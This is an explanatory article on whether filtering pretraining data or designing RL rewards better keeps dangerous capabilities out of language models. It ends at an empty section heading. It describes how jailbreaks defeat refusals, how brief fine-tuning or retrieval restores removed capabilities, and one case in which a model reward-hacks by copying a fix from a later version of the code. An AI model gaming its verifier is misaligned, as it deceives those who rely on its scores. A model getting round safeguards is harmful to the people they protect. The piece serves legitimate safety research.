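# Filtering pretraining data or designing rewards to keep dangerous capabilities out of AI models

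## What are the two levers, and what does each act on?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It gets its abilities from training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until its output fits the training data or earns a high score. Some of these abilities are dangerous. Developers worry, for instance, about models that could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

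A developer who wants a model to lack a dangerous capability can act at two points in training. Pretraining data filtering acts on the corpus, the body of text on which the model first trains. Before training starts, it removes selected documents or even selected tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Reward design acts on reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. The developer chooses which tasks to include and which behaviour earns a high score. Much of the disagreement about the two methods is over whether practising tasks in RL can make up for text missing from the corpus.

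### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the institute publishes nearly everything about how it trains them, while most companies publish little about their models' training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data, code and intermediate models for every stage.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model starts with random parameters, processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that followed. The Olmo team repeated this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other documents. By learning to predict tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts, a rough ability to reason and write code, and whatever the corpus contains about pathogens.

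Midtraining, which some developers call annealing, continues the same training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. *ReMiT* (2026) describes how the share of mathematics, code and worked reasoning goes up while the size of each adjustment to the model shrinks quickly. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term "midtraining" has no settled definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. A small amount of text can improve a model considerably at this stage. All nine benchmark scores that Ettinger and colleagues list by stage for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose during midtraining, one of them from 48.4 to 69.7, on less than 4% as much text as pretraining had used. Anyone who filters the pretraining corpus therefore has to filter the midtraining texts as well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered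 both to remove biology texts from the training data of several models.

Midtraining also makes filtering and reward design harder to separate. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, report that successful RL attempts are also used as training examples in midtraining. If a developer leaves a task out of RL but doesn't filter solved examples of it out of the midtraining data, the model still trains on that task.

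The model as it stands at this point, before any further training, is the base model. It continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) presents it with prompts and good answers and trains it, again by next-token prediction, to produce answers of that kind. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million such examples for the 32-billion-parameter model, many of them with reasoning that other companies' models had written. Preference tuning followed, on 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then RL on roughly 100,000 prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat. The model's scores after each step, in per cent, moved unevenly:

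| Benchmark | SFT | Preference tuning | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

RL substantially raised scores for mathematics and instruction-following, while scores for factual knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. This fits the idea that models learn facts in pretraining and improve their skills through RL. But few of the RL prompts targeted factual knowledge, so we can't tell from these scores whether RL could teach facts.

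The two levers also act at different times. The Olmo team took 56 days to make the first version of this model, about 47 for the base model and nine for everything after it. A developer has to settle on a filter before spending most of the budget, but can still change rewards in the last few days. Fixing a mistake in the filter requires a new pretraining run. Measuring a filter's effect is expensive for the same reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this by pretraining pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data.

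### One coding task, step by step

An RL environment is a task setting with tools and a scoring rule, in which a model acts and trains on its score. In a harmless example of the kind Barber and Denain describe, a code repository contains a calendar function that returns the wrong date for 29 February, so one of the repository's tests fails. The model receives a prompt to fix the bug, and it can open files, edit them and run code. When it stops, a separate program called the verifier runs all the tests and returns the reward, which is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

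The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares them. Ettinger and colleagues compute an "advantage" for each attempt, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

*Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)*

Here *G* is the number of attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and the choices in the other six less likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

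RL needs a model to succeed at a task at least occasionally, because otherwise it has nothing to reinforce. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed want a model to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, before they train it on that task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will produce a success in only about 6% of groups of 64 attempts.

The verifier checks only whether the tests pass. A model that looks up the fix in a later version of the repository, which has happened in practice, earns the same reward of 1 as a model that debugs the code honestly, so training reinforces both behaviours equally. A developer who objects to a behaviour can penalise it by keeping the task in RL but lowering the reward when the behaviour occurs. Or the developer can withhold the whole class of tasks, or only the offending attempts, so that they neither reinforce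 nor discourage the behaviour.

### The argument and its premises

Whether filtering or reward design deserves the greater effort depends on what RL does to a base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate two possibilities. Elicitation makes reliable a behaviour that the base model could already produce, if rarely. Capability creation lets a model do what its base model could not do within any realistic number of attempts. The central argument then consists of two conditionals:

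- If RL only elicits, a capability that is missing after pretraining stays missing, and the corpus is the point of control.
- If RL creates capabilities, a clean corpus is not enough, and the tasks and rewards become the point of control.

Some simple mathematics makes the elicitation view attractive. Many RL methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from the base model. Under such a penalty, as Li and Liu show, the optimal trained model gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* with probability

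*q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)*

where *p₀* is the base model's probability for that answer, *R* is the reward, *β* is the strength of the penalty and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. RL of this kind multiplies what the base model already offers. An answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. An answer that the base model gives once in a million tries can draw level with one that it gives nearly every time only if the difference in reward, divided by *β*, reaches about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million.

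The formula alone can't show whether RL stays within the base model's reach. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so "missing" can only mean out of practical reach, and Li and Liu define their terms accordingly. Practical reach grows with the number of attempts, and search or tools can extend it further. The formula also no longer applies without the drift penalty, which Ettinger and colleagues dropped from their RL and say is commonly dropped. The question therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the published experiments disagree. The answer may also differ between fields, since some dangers depend mainly on facts that a model may lack and others on skill that it can practise.

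If RL only elicits capabilities the base model already has, leaving hazardous tasks out of RL doesn't remove those capabilities. A base model trained on many texts about a subject still has the capability, though it appears rarely and unreliably, and someone else can bring it out with further training. Filtering the pretraining data may still help even if RL creates capabilities, because it leaves RL less knowledge to build on.

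Both conditionals also rest on unstated premises. Treating the corpus as the point of control assumes that filters catch what matters. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so software decides what to remove, and it will miss some of it. Even a small remainder could be enough for RL to build on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found with small models and synthetic arithmetic problems that RL could build on a setting with 1% exposure in pretraining, but not on one with 0.1%. A model can also take facts from outside its parameters. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

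Developers who withhold a task from training assume that the model won't learn the skill from other tasks. That assumption might be wrong. To fix the calendar bug, a model has to work through unfamiliar code, guess where the fault lies and test the guess, much as a person does when looking for security holes. Researchers call it transfer when training on some tasks improves performance on related tasks that were not in the training. If transfer is strong, a developer would have to withhold a lot of ordinary programming along with the hacking.

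Finally, the argument assumes that nobody retrains the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users may restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on their own texts. Users could also train it in their own RL environments, giving it the practice that the developer withheld.

### Lacking a capability and declining to use it

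A model may fail to give dangerous help because it is unable to, or because its training makes it refuse. Filtering and withholding aim to make the model unable to give such help. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests but leaves the capability in place. Deployment classifiers are separate programs that screen a running model's prompts and answers without changing the model.

The difference becomes clear when someone gets around the safeguard with a jailbreak, a prompt that stops a model from refusing. A jailbreak is useful only if the model can supply the harmful information. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the research group's shorter account of the filtering study it led, gives the example of a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb. Such a model is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses a request.

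How much this matters depends on who holds the model's parameters, also called weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them on its own servers and gives users access through an interface, so it can run classifiers, watch for misuse and correct mistakes later. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and retrain it. Users can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

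In their survey of earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer, consistently undo the techniques developers had proposed for making safeguards in open-weight models hard to remove. This is why researchers are interested in tamper resistance, the amount of further training needed to restore a removed or suppressed capability. Tamper resistance also offers a rough way to tell whether a capability is absent or only suppressed. If the capability comes back after brief training on unrelated text, the model almost certainly had it all along.

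### WMDP-Bio

Directly testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon would require questions too dangerous to publish, so Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, contains about 1,200 questions by EleutherAI's count. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. Yi-34B, an open-weight model of the time, scored 76.3%. The questions cover knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself, such as the history of bioweapons or the properties of viruses used to carry genes into cells.

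WMDP-Bio is a proxy, so it might measure the wrong thing. While writing the test, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers trained them to forget the subject. This is decent evidence that the public questions measure dangerous knowledge, at least of facts. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score shows much less, because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP-Bio is therefore better for judging filters than rewards, since RL trains the multi-step competence that the questions leave out.

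Middling scores also need careful interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, without any knowledge of biology. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. On a further set of 1,076 questions, they had the model rate each answer separately so that it couldn't compare them.

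## Does reinforcement learning create capabilities or bring out latent ones?

To judge whether RL has added a capability, researchers need to know what the base model could do before, and a single attempt is a poor guide. A model that finds the right answer once in fifty tries will usually look incapable. They therefore measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

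*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. A problem with a 2% chance per attempt has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@128 of 92%.

If RL only makes rare successes common, a base model should be able to solve every problem that its RL-trained version solves, given enough attempts. If RL creates capabilities, the base model should still fail on some of those problems at any practical number of attempts (*k*).

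### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for several families of models, and its result started the current debate. On mathematics benchmarks, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the RL-trained versions did better when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up with and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model with 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

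Reinforcement learning can leave a model able to solve fewer problems than before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a polarising effect, in which RL raises the success rate on some problems to near certainty while the rate on others falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%.

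Lucky guesses could also produce the crossover, since a faulty derivation sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such questions that it answered correctly, and the RL-trained model did so for 23 of 25. Luck is hardly a concern in programming, because a program has to pass every test.

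*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a smaller test with the same outcome. The base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the RL model solved 19. The RL model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result. Thirty problems is a small sample, and the report limits its conclusion to the team's own training method.

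Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger model. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model over the whole range of *k*. A model can thus learn new ways of reasoning after pretraining, but here it learned them from text, so a developer who relies on filtering has to filter that text too.

It is less clear how far these results extend to current training. Most of the RL runs were short and trained models to give single answers to mathematics or programming problems. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per prompt in training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, and they left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. They also suggest that new abilities might come from repeated interaction with an environment, which RL environments with tools provide.

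### Longer training

The best-known claim to the contrary comes from Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that ProRL, their recipe for prolonged RL, expands the range of problems a model can solve. According to *What Broke & Why*, ProRL uses more training steps and a broad mix of tasks, and it periodically resets the reference model used to measure how far the trained model has drifted.

Resetting the reference model changes the mathematics of the elicitation view. In Li and Liu's formula, one round of training multiplies the base model's probability for an answer by exp(*R*/*β*), before rescaling. If the trained model becomes the new reference, a second round multiplies by the same factor again, and after *n* rounds the total factor is exp(*nR*/*β*). Several rounds can therefore make an answer common when one round would have left it rare. But the answer can be rewarded only if it appears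 in at least one attempt.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest data on both short and long training. Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. Researchers usually train a new autoencoder for each model, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues instead trained a single autoencoder on the base model and all its RL checkpoints together, then kept it fixed, so they could follow each feature through training.

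In one short RL run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model mainly learned to put its answers in the format the grader required. The run mostly strengthened features for layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around a final answer. The model's score counted only answers that were both correct and in the required format. When researchers artificially added the layout features to the original model, without RL, this score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% that RL had achieved. Without the format requirement, RL had raised accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

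Du and colleagues then took a mathematics model of the same size and picked out 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong in its most likely answer and the RL-trained model got right. When they let the base model try each problem 64 times, it solved 23.5% on the first sampled attempt, 78% within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. This supports elicitation, but the test was easy, because problems that the base model solves about once in four attempts are well within its abilities.

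Longer training had a larger effect. The first model had appeared to plateau because its training updates were shrinking over time. When the researchers restarted it from that point and trained it for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy without the format requirement rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The gain is real but could still be elicitation, because the 29-problem test used the other model and nobody has checked whether this one's base model could have solved the additional problems with enough attempts.

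A comparison with prompting points to the same limit. Worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached with RL. On the harder MATH-500, they raised its score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL, so prompting reproduced much less of RL's gain on the harder problems.

### Why RL needs a first success

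Whatever RL can do in the end, it has to start from some success. For a group of *G* attempts at one task, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

*g = (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x)*

Here *π(yᵢ|x)* is the probability the model gives to attempt *yᵢ*, the gradient ∇log *π* points towards parameters that make this attempt more likely, and *Aᵢ* is the attempt's advantage. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so *g* is zero and the parameters don't change.

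With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a hard task produces a useful group only if at least one attempt succeeds. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*, the same expression as pass@k. For groups of 64:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006%, or one group in some 15,600 |

If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, nearly all the computation goes into groups of attempts that have no effect. The model also needs more than one success, since a single update changes it only slightly.

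Li and Liu describe the behaviours a base model can reach as a landscape. The model routinely produces behaviours that lie in basins. It produces those in the tails only under heavy sampling, but RL can make them common. Behaviours behind barriers require a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling rarely produces together. The model never produces behaviours without support, so RL can't reinforce them.

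Li and Liu argue that a larger reward for the final result does not get a model over a barrier, and that the way the model produces attempts has to change, for example through a search that keeps promising partial solutions, a reward for intermediate steps, or a tool that supplies missing information. Their paper is a theoretical argument without experiments, but a small calculation shows why it is plausible. Suppose a task has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. A complete solution appears once in 100,000 attempts, so only about one in 1,560 groups of 64 attempts contains one. If the model instead practises each step from a correct starting point and is rewarded for each step separately, almost every group of 64 attempts at a step contains a success.

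Reward design therefore includes how tasks are scored as well as which tasks are chosen. If a hazardous task stays in training but the model gets no credit for partial progress, the model may never learn it. Adding helpful intermediate rewards may create the capability.

### Combining known skills

Wang and colleagues based their case that RL creates capabilities on how success rates multiply across a chain of steps. If a model performs each of five steps correctly 30% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes the chain with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Slightly more than doubling the success rate for each step therefore makes the model about 70 times as likely to complete the chain.

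To test this, Wang and colleagues invented problems in four algebraic systems that were unlikely to appear in any training corpus. In one system, letters stand for digits in base 7, and the model has to add encrypted steps forwards and backwards along a line. They trained models by RL on 12,800 problems with a single operation, so RL never rewarded a multi-step solution. They then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% in at least one attempt in eight. On the problems they solved, their average success rate was about 60%.

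Whether this counts as creation depends on the number of attempts. A chain with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of appearing in 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of appearing in 1,000. Wang and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 128 attempts are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the base model might already have been able to solve some of these problems. For someone who wants to use the model, the difference between 0.24% and 60% is large whether or not it counts as creation.

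Other experiments found that skills do not combine so easily. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised mathematical skills separately in RL. They often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required two skills together, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. The results probably differ because each expression in Wang and colleagues' test already shows which operation comes next, so the model only has to carry it out correctly. In the *OMEGA* problems, the model also has to work out how the skills fit together.

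Researchers also disagree about whether RL can teach models to combine skills without having seen them combined. According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues (2025) first trained models on functions such as *f* and *g* separately and withheld the combination *f(g(x))*. RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and the ability carried over to new settings. A similar attempt failed in *Select and Improve* (2026), where models practised chains of three to five calculations in RL. Models that had learned only the individual calculations did not improve at all, while those that had seen two-part chains in fine-tuning improved substantially.

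Training on a whole task seems to be more powerful than training on its parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, whereas training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them. For developers who want to keep a capability out of a model, excluding the complete hazardous task from RL is therefore more important than excluding its separate parts.

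### Two measurements in place of a yes or no

Qu argues that whether RL creates capabilities depends on two measurable properties of the base model. One is full-solution support, or how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Researchers can estimate it as pass@k at the largest *k* their compute allows. The other is primitive coverage, or how reliably the model can carry out each necessary step when given the right starting point and told which operation to perform. Qu measures it by the success rate of the weakest step, since one unreliable step can block the whole solution.

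If a model can usually perform each step of a task and often produces full solutions, RL amplifies abilities it already has. If it can perform every step but almost never produces a full solution, it has trouble combining the steps, which RL may or may not overcome. If it also lacks some of the steps, it needs new training material before RL can help much.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation *F* moves the first digit to the end, and *G* adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying *F* and then *G* to 12345 gives 53451. Three small models received different fine-tuning and then the same RL on problems with two to four operations. The percentages show how often a single attempt succeeded on new problems, before and after RL:

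| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| *F* only, plus 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| *F* only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| *F* and *G* separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| *F* and *G*, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
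| *F* and *G*, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After separate training on *F* and *G*, all three models performed both operations almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned anything from RL. The training logs recorded that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before RL began, and those few successes were apparently enough. A small difference in how often a model happens to find a full solution can decide whether RL works, which may also explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded where *Select and Improve* reports failure.

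For Qwen3 with *F* and 300 combined examples, pass@64 rose from 3.3% to 37.6%, and pass@1 rose as well. If RL had only concentrated on solutions that were already easy to sample, as the elicitation view holds, pass@64 should have barely changed.

The models in that row had never received separate lessons on *G* and almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. They had still learned enough of it from 300 combined examples for RL to build on, while 100 examples gave RL nothing to work with. A filter that removes the textbook explanations of a technique but misses a few hundred worked cases may likewise leave enough for RL to build on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's results on exposure in pretraining suggest the same. Both studies used small models and artificial tasks, so the thresholds will not carry over to a real corpus. Qu also concedes that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage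 predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

### Reasoning habits in the corpus

Models also learn general habits from the corpus that determine how much they gain from RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of about the same size on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first. After the same 250 steps of RL, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

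Gandhi and colleagues traced the gap to four habits: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed these habits far more often than Llama. To test whether they caused the gap, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama on solutions that displayed them, then repeated the RL. Llama then matched Qwen, even when every solution in the fine-tuning data ended in a wrong answer, so the improvement did not depend on seeing correct answers. When the examples contained only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30–35%.

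In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected and rewritten to bring out these habits, and Llama's progress under RL again matched Qwen's. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work Qu summarises, varied the pretraining mix and likewise found that RL amplified patterns the models had already learned from it.

These results show that pretraining data can determine how much RL achieves, but they do little to help a developer block a particular dangerous capability. Checking one's work and backing out of dead ends are useful in nearly every subject, and a model can learn these skills from mathematics. Filtering out hazardous biology leaves them in place, and filtering them out too would damage the model's reasoning across subjects.

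### What each answer means for the two levers

If RL only amplifies capabilities the base model already has, leaving a task out of RL training doesn't remove the capability, because users can still get a correct answer by sampling many times. At a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Filtering pretraining data is then more effective, since it can lower the base model's success rate. Leaving the task out of RL still helps when wrong answers are hard to detect. A programmer can run 300 candidate programs in minutes, but someone who has to test each answer in a laboratory needs a model that is usually right.

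Filtering can keep a dangerous capability out even if RL still includes related tasks, provided the base model lacks necessary steps and has seen almost no complete solutions, because its attempts then earn no reward. How long this lasts depends on what the filter missed and on whether the model gets solutions another way, such as through distillation or a search tool. A pass-or-fail reward also carries little information, so it supplies missing facts slowly.

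The mixed case is the hardest for both data filtering and reward design. Ordinary programming texts can teach a model the debugging skills that the calendar bug called for, and no developer will want to filter those texts out. If RL then rewards the model for combining these skills to break into a system, it produces a hazardous capability. Developers therefore have to rely on reward design, and the obvious first step is to leave the complete hazardous task out of training. That is not enough if the steps combine as readily as they did for Wang and colleagues, because practice on the harmless parts would then raise the success rate on the whole task. Finding out whether cyber skill arises this way would require studying models whose developers left cyber tasks out of training.

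Since the answer varies with the model and the task, a developer would do well to test the base model before choosing an approach. Sampling the model many times on a harmless proxy for the dangerous task gives an estimate of how often it already produces full solutions, and testing the steps separately shows whether it can do each one. If it can do the steps but rarely produces a full solution, the choice of RL tasks deserves the most attention. However, repeated failure is only weak evidence that RL won't produce the capability. Before RL, Gemma failed in all 9,600 attempts at Qu's held-out problems, but after 150 training updates it solved almost half of the problems on the first attempt.

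## Which dangers depend on knowledge and which on skill?

A model can fail at a dangerous task because it lacks a necessary fact or because it can't carry out the steps reliably. Reinforcement learning is much better at making steps reliable than at supplying facts, so a developer choosing between filtering and reward design needs to know which of these limits the model. A knowledge-bound hazard depends mainly on facts the model may lack, such as specialised findings about a pathogen. A skill-bound hazard depends mainly on carrying out many steps competently, as in finding the fault in an unfamiliar program. A model can practise such skills on tasks with feedback.

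### How much a reward can teach

The distinction rests on how little information a reward carries. One bit is the information that settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, learning whether it passed or failed provides on average

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

bits. The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1% it is only about 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and another failure is hardly news. A text with the correct answer provides −log₂ *p* bits, or 6.6 bits at the same success rate.

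The blog post *bits per sample* compares pretraining with learning from reward, using the unfinished sentence "The sky is". Pretraining gives the model the next word, "blue", and immediately makes that word more likely. A model learning by trial and reward might wrongly guess "halcyon", then "serendipity", and so on through a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

An arbitrary ten-digit number is far harder to guess. Suppose an RL task asks for the catalogue number of a certain vase in a museum, and the model has no access to the catalogue. There are ten billion possibilities, and nothing about the vase hints at the right one. A guess with nine correct digits earns zero reward, just like a guess with none. If the model makes 64 attempts at a time, only about one group in 156 million would contain a success, and the model would learn nothing from the others. A single sentence in the corpus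 contains the whole number, though the model may have to train on it several times before it remembers.

| Chance of guessing the answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from a text with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 0.0000000035 | 33 |

A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, describes 60 training runs on almost the same problem, in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and *N*. In theory, a model trained on the answer itself needs to see it only once, while a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards needs a number of attempts proportional to *N*. The blogger reports that the results matched this prediction. This was an informal test on a toy problem, but the mathematics almost rules out any other result.

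*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why longer attempts don't get around the limit. In the RL update, the gradient depends only on the model and the attempt, so only the advantage carries information about what earns a reward. An attempt of many thousand tokens therefore still provides about one bit. By this count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 5.3 million attempts, received at most 5.3 million bits from its rewards. Text contains very roughly one bit per token, so this is as much information as in about 5.3 million tokens of text, a millionth of what Olmo 3 processed in pretraining. Thinking Machines cautions that the limit may apply only to this family of RL methods. A method that also trained the model to predict what it observes could extract more from each attempt.

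Debugging is different because small improvements raise the success rate. Suppose a model starts half its attempts at the calendar bug by reading the failing test's output and the other half by editing the code. It succeeds in 10% of the attempts that begin with reading and 2% of the others, or 6% overall. About five in six successes then begin with reading, so training strengthens that habit and the overall rate climbs towards 10%. With more successes, training can strengthen other useful habits in the same way, such as rerunning the tests after each change. Each attempt also becomes more informative as the model improves, since the reward provides 0.33 bits per attempt at a 6% success rate and 0.47 bits at 10%.

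RL often improves a model sharply within a few hundred steps, even though rewards carry little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, suggests that this works because all of the information in rewards concerns success at the task. Pretraining provides far more information, but most of it concerns words that don't affect the task. The little information in rewards is enough if the base model is already close to what the task requires, but it is not enough to learn a language from scratch or, by the same reasoning, a large body of facts.

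Partial credit could make even the catalogue number learnable. If the verifier gave a tenth of a point for each correct digit, about six guesses in 64 would get any given digit right, and training could settle all ten digits. But the verifier can only score the digits if someone has put the number into it. A developer who keeps hazardous facts out of both the corpus and the verifiers won't teach them by accident in this way. The exception is a task where the reward depends on a real outcome, such as whether a program crashes or an experiment works.

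### When the model can look facts up

A model that works from memory can't give the catalogue number, but many RL environments provide tools. If the museum's catalogue is online, a model with a search engine only has to find the right page and copy the digits, which RL can teach quickly. A model that never saw a hazardous fact in pretraining could likewise learn to look it up when needed. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list retrieval among the attacks that filtering can't stop.

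A model that looks up a fact during RL probably doesn't store it firmly in its parameters. Once the page containing the fact is in context, the model already assigns a probability close to one to the text it needs to copy. Raising that probability changes little, and the model will need the page again next time. The danger is greater if the developer reuses successful attempts in midtraining, as Barber and Denain's interviewees described, because the record of an attempt includes the page. The developer would then have to filter these records too.

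Search also shifts some control from training to deployment. The developer of a closed-weight model can decide which sites its search tool reaches, but users of an open-weight model can connect it to whatever documents they have.

### How to place a hazard

Developers can use three experiments on a harmless proxy task to find out what limits a model. The simplest is to put the relevant documents in the prompt. If the model's performance recovers, it lacked facts. If it still fails, it can't use the facts, and more documents won't help much. The documents shouldn't contain a finished solution, because the model could just copy it.

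Another experiment is to sample many attempts and see whether pass@k keeps rising, which would mean that RL has solutions to reinforce. If pass@k stays near zero, the model may lack a fact or have trouble combining the steps. The task needs open answers and a checker that lucky guesses rarely satisfy. Multiple-choice questions don't work because a model guessing randomly among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so pass@k would rise even if the model knew nothing.

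Developers can also train the model on related but harmless tasks and then test it on the proxy again. If the score rises, the hazard depends at least partly on skill. Fixing a thousand other bugs may well help the model fix the calendar bug, whereas memorising the catalogue numbers of a thousand other vases won't help it supply the number of this one.

The results need to be read together, because a model that fails even with the documents, no matter how many times it tries, could still succeed after a short course of practice, as Qu's Gemma model did.

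### Biological weapons

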